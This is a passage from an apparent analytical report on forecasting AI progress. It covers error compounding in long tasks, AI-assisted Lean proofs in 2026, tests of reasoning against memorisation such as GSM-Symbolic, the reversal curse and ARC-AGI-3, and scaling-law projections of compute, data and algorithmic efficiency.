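To test the assumptions, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as more words came in, which needs no planning. Without thinking first, Qwen3-32B was nearly always right on the first step, but by the fifteenth turn more than half of its runs contained a mistake. Its error rate also rose as it went on. When the researchers put wrong totals into the earlier conversation, models made more mistakes afterwards, and larger models had the same problem. Assuming constant accuracy therefore overestimated how well these models would do over many steps.

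Thinking removed this effect in the Qwen3 models. It also let models do far more steps in one go. With a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models that had to answer without thinking couldn't get beyond six.

Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate either. A first mistake at around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk tower only 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved it, so each move must have become harder as the tower grew.

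On METR's software tasks, success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than LeCun's argument would predict. If GPT-5 had a constant chance of a fatal error per minute of human time, its original horizon of 137 minutes would imply 9% success on eight-hour tasks. The curve fitted to its results gives 26%. The slower decline could mean that GPT-5 was correcting its errors, but a mixture of tasks it always passes and tasks it always fails would have a similar effect.

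The assumption that fails when a model can find and repair its mistakes is that one error ruins the whole task. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong, and a check catches some of these errors so that the model can redo the step. If the checks are independent, the chance of finishing with no error left is:

| Share of errors caught | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
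| None | 37% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 90% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 36% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Catching nine errors in ten lets the model do a task ten times as long at about the same success rate. Unless the check is perfect, errors still compound, but much more slowly. The model also redoes few steps, since only about one in a hundred goes wrong.

How many of its own errors a model catches has to be tested. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to verify their answers didn't fully solve the problem. A model that misunderstands a rule may make the same mistake when it checks its work, so an outside check is usually better.

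Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting as the check. They had a system solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and it made no mistakes. Each move went to a fresh copy of the model, which saw only what it needed for that move. The system asked repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and threw out badly formatted answers because these often come with faulty reasoning. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right one wins with probability

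pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, requiring an answer to lead by three votes gives a 34% chance of getting all million moves right, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. Relatively small models without reasoning training were accurate enough. But voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. People had also decided how to divide the task into steps, which is much of the job in a research project or a legal case.

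### The proofs of 2026

Proofs are a much harder test of long reasoning than puzzles, because no one knows the steps in advance. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

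Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. If each line were a step and one error ruined the proof, a model working without checks would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of success. Neither Claude nor a human mathematician has to be that accurate, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow and the author can try again. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table above.

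However, the number of lines is a poor measure of how much reasoning the proof needed. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also links to a check of a shortened proof from 25 November. The shortened proof has 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

People contributed a great deal to the claimed proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reporting that Levent Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude's part seems to have grown towards the end, as Alpöge says in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

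Some other results needed much less guidance. Torres mentions 377 that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. In September, OpenAI had published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" (produce infinite speeds) when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

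It is harder to say how much of the Navier–Stokes method came from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used extensive help from AI to produce and release their own proof of blowup without an outside force. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) covers that proof, which also has a computer-checkable version.

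Formal checking matters because a long argument can look convincing and still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared online. It was written by a person in ordinary mathematical prose, and within hours readers using AI reported problems in it. A computer can check a Lean proof in far less time than the months experts can spend looking for a gap in such a draft.

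People still have to make sure the computer checked the right statement and checked it correctly. A program could validly prove a statement that only resembles the Riemann hypothesis, or it could exploit a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) deals with both risks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein found that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

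These checks establish that the proof is correct, but they don't explain it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, and the 22 November version still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove. Mathematicians who want to use the ideas elsewhere have a lot of work to do.

### What survives of the claim

The 2026 proofs show that language models can reason through long problems when they have expert guidance, many attempts and a reliable checker. They don't show how often the models succeed.

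A transformer with a fixed number of layers is also still limited in what it can answer in one pass, and more training won't remove that limit. It matters mainly when a model answers without thinking first. If a model fails a multi-step question, a tester should therefore try again with a higher effort setting before concluding that the model can't do the task.

Language models are still weak at long tasks when nothing outside the model checks their work. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, so its conclusion would have been wrong even if every later step had been sound. The number of steps that models can complete before making such a mistake has risen quickly, so a failure at a particular length is a poor guide to what next year's models will do. Progress may be slower on work that is hard to verify, because a model has less feedback to correct itself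 with.

An employer can measure how much checks help an agent with long jobs by giving it the same kind of job at several lengths, such as reconciling 10, 100 and 1,000 invoices. The agent does each length once without checks and once with a program or a person checking each batch. If success falls with length only in the runs without checks, the agent can do long jobs if someone builds in checks. If success falls about as much in both, either the checks miss errors or the agent can't fix the errors they find.

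## Testing how models learn and handle unfamiliar problems

A model may answer a question correctly because it worked out the answer or because the question was in its training data. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a 2023 example in which GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Mitchell and other critics argue that language models rely heavily on patterns from their training text and struggle with problems that differ too much from that text.

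Researchers test whether a model is reasoning or recalling an answer by changing a problem it can solve, so that the remembered answer would be wrong but the same reasoning would still work. The changed problem must be no harder than the original, because otherwise the added difficulty could explain a lower score. Testers should use many changed versions, since a single failure may be bad luck, and should also give them to people.

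### Changing names, numbers and clauses

GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic questions. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 different ways. They tested 25 models, and average scores were lower on the new questions than on the originals. Changing only the names had little effect, but changing the numbers lowered scores more. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

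Some of this evidence was weaker than it looked. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that Gemma2-9B's score varied by more than 12 points between sets of 100 new questions, but chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model has an 85% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 16 points apart.

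Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. To allow for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so every extra digit adds about one. When they included this measure in the analysis, half of the eight changes were no longer significant.

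Twenty tests at the 5% level should produce about one false positive, so eight significant results are too many to be explained by chance. A few of these models probably depended on familiar wording or numbers, but they were all small open models from 2024 or earlier.

A small trial in *INDUCTION* (2026) tested newer models on 30 logic puzzles, before and after replacing every symbol with a nonsense word such as "Blorp". GPT-5.2 solved 20 of the original puzzles and 22 of the renamed ones, while Gemini 3 went from 12 to 10. Thirty puzzles are too few to detect a modest effect, but a model that depended on the usual symbols would have done far worse on the renamed ones.

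Adding an irrelevant clause had a much larger effect in 2024. In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered scores by up to 65%. Only some models improved when shown eight worked versions of the same question without the clause.

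School exercises rarely include irrelevant information, so a model trained on them may learn that every number matters. Some pupils may make the same mistake, so a fair test needs human answers too. Długosz and colleagues didn't repeat this part of the study, so the 65% figure describes models from 2024. A reader can test a current chatbot by writing ten questions that include irrelevant information.

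### Reversing a fact

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models often can't. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each. When a question followed the order of the training text, from description to name, the model was right 96.7% of the time. When the question reversed the order, the model was almost never right, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

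GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when given only her name. These results are less direct evidence than those from the invented facts, because no one outside OpenAI knows which sentences were in GPT-4's training data.

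Next-token training is the likely reason that models trained on "A is B" can fail to infer "B is A". A sentence of the form "A is B" teaches the model to predict B after A, but gives it no practice at predicting A after B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that reduce this problem and found that reversal works only if the model also has to predict A during training. Even then, the model seems to store the two directions separately, so the better score doesn't mean that it has formed a single concept of the fact.

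Several remedies provide that extra practice. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, are also less prone to the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns testers that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always produce a valid question. For example, "Paris is a city" is true, but "Name a city" has many correct answers besides "Paris".

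The problem affects recall from the weights. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. A chatbot with search can therefore find a page about Mary Lee Pfeiffer and name her son. Without search, it may fail to retrieve a fact stored in its weights, so a wrong answer to one wording of a question isn't good evidence that the model lacks the information.

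### Counting letters

A simpler explanation for DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK is that the model receives tokens, not letters. If "DEEP" is one token, the model can identify the one D in it only if it learned the token's spelling in training.

A model can solve this problem by spelling the word out first, because writing "D-E-E-P" puts each letter in its own token. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably this way, as Kalai and colleagues also reported in 2025. A model that can run programs can count the letters with one line of code.

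Splitting text into tokens can also cause errors in other tasks that depend on characters, such as solving anagrams and meeting strict length limits. It may affect arithmetic too, since a long number can take several tokens. As with multi-step questions, a tester should repeat a failed task with reasoning switched on.

### Inventing the rules

Renamed puzzles still have familiar structures, so a stricter test uses rules that the model can't have seen. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with a rearranged alphabet. In the normal alphabet, if "abcd" becomes "abce", "ijkl" should become "ijkm", and both people and models nearly always get this right. People still did well when the letters were reordered or replaced with symbols, but the GPT models of the time usually failed, according to Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*.

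ARC-AGI is the best-known series of tests of this kind. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the original visual puzzles, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs the series. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and has 135 small games. At each turn, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of colored squares and a list of allowed actions. No one explains the objects, the rules or what counts as winning.

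A score of 100% means completing every level with no more actions than the median person who finished it. That median leaves out people who got stuck, so it is a more demanding baseline than an average member of the public. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* tested 458 members of the public and kept a game if at least two of them beat it, so a game could be included even if most people who tried it didn't finish. On the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

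These are verified scores on games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. They come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, for the first two rows, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for September and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, for December:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
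| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Best at launch | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past actions and some short notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

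Better harnesses and better models have both raised scores. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) makes the skeptical case, and NVIDIA (2026) reports that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. But the best verified score in the standard setup also rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September, so the models improved a great deal too. The setup that keeps a model's reasoning is closer to human conditions, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard setup tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, which is also reasonable to measure.

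When its reasoning was kept, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more trial and error than people. The result is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't learn new rules. However, the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and developers can train models on similar ones. ARC Prize says the result isn't proof of general intelligence.

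GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run was also expensive, at $18,817. At most 110 of the games are unpublished, so it cost at least $171 per game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt plus $5 per completed game, or about $35 per completed game at a 42% success rate. Costs can probably fall a long way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.6% on a contest leaderboard with an open model running on a single graphics card for nine hours.

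Scores have risen on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, which has no interactive game. In December 2025, the best commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). A year later, the winning contest entry scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous winner.

### Why ability is uneven

GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but it scored under 8% on games that members of the public can play until OpenAI changed the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says this contrast puzzled the company. In one game, no leading model got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it kept its reasoning. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game finished it.

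Researchers call this unevenness jagged intelligence. In people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, but Mitchell argues that this isn't true of language models. She says that people actively seek information, have bodies and care about the results of what they do, while models mostly learn by predicting text. She also warns that a model can get the right answer for the wrong reasons. For example, one network for classifying skin lesions had partly learned to look for a ruler, because photographs of malignant lesions often included one.

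Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, said in the fall of 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," and he thinks the problem is fundamental. If he is right, a model needs far more examples than a person to become good at a task, and small gaps in its training will cause surprising failures.

Some of the unevenness has more ordinary causes. Tasks that seem similar to people, such as spelling a word and explaining its meaning, can be very different for a model. Developers also train models more intensively on tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and code. The puzzle games show that a model can, for lack of a memory, appear to lack an ability it has.

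The strongest evidence on the other side comes from mathematics in 2026. No model could have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training text, because there wasn't one. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees the same abilities in these proofs and in ARC-AGI-3, including planning, memory and exploration. The team says that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalized them. It is designing ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test whether AI can invent new ideas.

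These results refute the strong claim that models only repeat what they have read. They don't refute Sutskever's claim about how well models generalize from their training, because a model could need enormous amounts of mathematical practice and still prove new theorems afterwards. Mitchell's practical warning also stands, since a model's ability to prove a theorem gives an employer little reason to expect that it can work with charts.

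### Learning after release

A released model's weights are normally fixed, but it can still learn within a task. Its context window (the text it can take in at once) holds the instructions, the examples and everything that has happened so far. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC games this way. It wrote the rules in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan its moves.

What a model learns in this way disappears when the conversation ends, unless software saves it. Frieder's agents tested guesses about each game with short batches of actions. They saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files that remained available after the context window filled up. Faisal describes another approach, from Alexis Fox and colleagues, that gives the model a complete record of what it saw and did, which it can search with code.

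Rereading 100,000 tokens of notes costs $0.80 each time at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens, before any discount for repeated text. The agent also has to find the right note and apply it correctly. Notes work well for facts and procedures, such as which supplier needs a purchase order, but much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to write down.

The alternative is to keep updating the weights as the model works, which researchers call continual learning. Developers have several reasons not to do this with a public chatbot. New training can damage old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model that learns from its users may reveal one customer's information to another, or pick up errors that someone planted. Every update could change the model's behavior, so the developer would have to repeat its safety tests. Separate weights for each customer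 would also cost more to run.

Updating weights is also a poor way to learn a single fact. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each fact, all with the name before the description. The model could then give the description for a name only half the time, and couldn't give the name for a description at all. GPT-4 could use a fact in both directions after seeing it once in its prompt.

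Some narrow systems learn by updating their weights. ARC Prize describes SOAR, which trains a language model on its own attempts at puzzles and reached 52% on the first version of ARC-AGI. Frieder's entry in the 2026 contest didn't train any weights on the test games, and stored everything it learned during a game in its context and files. This written memory worked over nine hours of puzzles, but that is weak evidence of whether an agent's notes would stay useful in a job that lasts for years and keeps changing.

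An employer can test whether an agent learns from correction by giving two agents the same series of twenty similar jobs. One has its mistakes corrected and keeps notes, while the other starts fresh each time. If the agent with notes isn't making fewer mistakes than the other by the end, its memory isn't helping, and someone will have to keep making the same corrections.

### How much data a model and a child need

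A child who hears 20,000 words a day will hear about 73 million in ten years. Meta trained Llama 3, an open model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 150,000 times as many as the child hears.

The comparison is unfair to the model in some ways. The child also learns from sight, touch and other people's reactions, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. Science News notes that babies learn concepts first and words later, while a language model starts from the words. The model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no ten-year-old knows. But even if only a thousandth of the text helped with everyday language, the model would have needed about 150 times as much as the child.

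A model that needs a lot of data in pretraining may still learn quickly afterwards. GPT-6 Astra was trained on more text than anyone could read, but it then learned a new game in fewer moves than most people needed. Data needs also depend on the method. CompressARC, which ARC Prize also describes, has no pretraining. It trains on one puzzle at a time and solves about 20% to 34% of the first ARC-AGI set, though it can't do anything else.

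For a forecaster, the gap matters most in fields with little data. Developers can generate millions of programming exercises, but there are few records of what has gone wrong at a particular factory. If models continue to need far more examples than people, they will improve more slowly on that kind of work unless they can learn it from notes and a few examples provided in their context.

### Will a weakness last?

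When a critic reports that chatbots can't do a task, three checks help predict whether they will still fail at it in a year or two.

To see whether a weakness is shrinking from one generation of models to the next, the tester should use the same unpublished questions and the same setup each time. Otherwise, a new harness (the software around the model) can raise scores even if the model is no better. A steady rise is a reason to expect further improvement, even if the scores are still very low. If scores haven't improved over several generations, waiting for a bigger model probably won't help.

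If a weakness vanishes when the model has tools, notes or more reasoning, users can already avoid it, and developers can build the remedy into the product. The model may still have the weakness without these aids, but that may not matter much to users.

If a weakness has a known mechanism, the mechanism indicates what would have to change. A harness that deletes the model's reasoning is easy to fix. Nearly all chatbots use tokens and next-token prediction, so weaknesses that come from them will probably last in the bare model until developers change the design or add training to compensate.

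In July 2026, these checks would have given the right answer about ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Keeping the model's reasoning nearly tripled its score on the public games, and the cause was clear. About five weeks after OpenAI published that finding, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. A forecaster who had looked only at the 7.8% would have been badly wrong, but one success picked with hindsight doesn't prove that the checks work in general.

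Applied to this section's other weaknesses, the checks give a more mixed picture:

| Weakness | Smaller in newer models? | Avoidable with tools, notes or reasoning? | Known cause? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscounting letters | Yes | Yes | Tokens hide the spelling |
| Failing to reverse a remembered fact | Uncertain | Yes, if search finds the fact | Next-token training |
| Using irrelevant information | Uncertain | Uncertain; o1-mini reasoned and still failed | Disputed |
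| Failing to learn from months of work | Uncertain | Partly, with notes | Fixed weights |

Models' weakness at learning from months of work looks the most likely to last. Their weights stay fixed as they work, and taking notes only partly makes up for that. Continual learning is the obvious remedy, but it creates problems of its own. Progress is also slow to measure, because testing what an agent learns in six months takes six months, and by then the developer will usually have released another model.

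## Forecasting from computing power, data and algorithms

A rising score shows that a weakness is shrinking, but not why, or when the improvement might stop. To investigate those questions, a forecaster can start from what developers put into a model. The forecaster first projects how much computing power and text developers will have and how efficiently they will use them, then uses a simple formula to calculate how well the resulting model will predict text. The last step is to estimate what such a model will be able to do, and this estimate is much less reliable than the calculation.

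### From size and data to loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size, its training data and the computing power used. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss (log-perplexity), N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since no one can predict every next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

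DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations (single additions or multiplications), which for Chinchilla comes to 5.9 × 10²³. If developers have ten times as much computing power and split it evenly, they can increase both the weights and the tokens by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The last column of this table uses corrected constants:

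| Computing power | Weights | Tokens | Loss | Loss, corrected constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

Before rounding, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072, the second by 0.051 and the third by 0.036. Each increase is ten times as large as the one before but lowers the loss by about 70% as much.

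*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from DeepMind's charts and found that the published constants fitted it badly. Its corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these values, the predicted reduction in loss from a hundredfold increase in computing power is nearly 30% smaller than with the original constants. Both versions show diminishing returns, so the correction affects the size of a forecast more than its direction.

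### How much computing power developers will use

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. It estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Extending that trend from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives a forecast of roughly 3 to 6 × 10²⁷ operations per training run by September 2026.

That projection would have been at least 27 times too high for most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a disclosure by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish that these models each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took much less. OpenAI and Google may have used more computing power.

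A shortage of power or chips probably doesn't explain such small runs. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicted that individual AI companies would have one-gigawatt data center campuses by 2026. If such a campus runs 500,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, it could complete a training run of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take a little over two days.

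Developers need most of their computing power for things other than their biggest training run, including experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, according to 机器之心. But he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. A forecaster should therefore project a company's total computing power separately from the size of its biggest run.

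Power and money will eventually limit both. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the power supply would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, and that chip production would allow somewhat more. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is nearly 50 times what the one-gigawatt campus could do in 100 days. At roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, building enough capacity to finish it in that time with today's chips would cost more than $2 trillion. Better chips would lower the cost, but investors would still have to expect very large returns.

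### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

How soon the text runs out depends on how developers divide computing power between weights and tokens. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, a training run would use all 300 trillion tokens at 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, at least 270 times what most of the 2026 Claude models took. But developers often train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight. At that ratio, the text would run out at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

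Developers can also train on the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text. Beyond that, the benefit of repeating it fell quickly.

Synthetic data, which models write themselves, can add far more. It works best when a program can check it. For example, a developer can have a model write a hundred solutions to a mathematics problem and keep only those with the right answer. Without such a check, the model's errors end up in the next model's training text. Synthetic data also can't supply facts that no one has recorded, so it will help less with specialized work than with mathematics or programming.

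### Better algorithms and falling prices

Better algorithms let developers reach the same loss with less computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

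Combined with four- to fivefold annual growth in computing power, that would have the same effect as multiplying computing power by 11 to 14 each year. A forecaster would then expect the loss to move down about one row of the table each year, falling by less each time.

The two trends aren't independent, though. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more in larger training runs. In a made-up example, a mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token) multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If runs stopped growing, such improvements would stop becoming more valuable. A forecaster who projected slower growth in computing power but kept the 2.8-fold rate for algorithms would overestimate progress.

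Kaplan thinks algorithms have improved so quickly that they now account for most of the growth in ability. McCandlish's disclosure supports this, since Anthropic kept advancing the frontier with fairly small training runs. Outsiders can count chips and power stations, but algorithms are the hardest input for them to project because companies keep their best methods secret.

Outsiders can observe prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That decline reflects cheaper hardware and smaller models as well as better algorithms. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817. If the cost fell at that rate, the same result would cost about $1,450 after one year and $110 after two.

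Individual cases can differ a lot from the average. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. Some cheap models may reach the same score because developers trained them on similar questions, so the cost of real work may be falling more slowly. Even so, a claim that AI can do a job but costs too much is likely to go out of date quickly. The trend applies only to jobs that some model can already do.

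### Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The scaling law covers only pretraining, and OpenAI's figures show that a finished model can improve a lot even when its base model's loss barely changes.

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured it on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it kept out of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's figures and compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. This table combines the two sets of OpenAI figures, most of them from 机器之心's report:

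| OpenAI model | Released | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | Unreleased | 0.732 | |

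From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's scores also rose while the loss stayed about the same. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5, all with a loss of about 0.279 on Anthropic's own scale.

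A forecaster who used only the loss would have missed the largest improvement of 2024 and early 2025, which came from reinforcement learning. It is harder to predict whether reinforcement learning will keep producing gains of that size.

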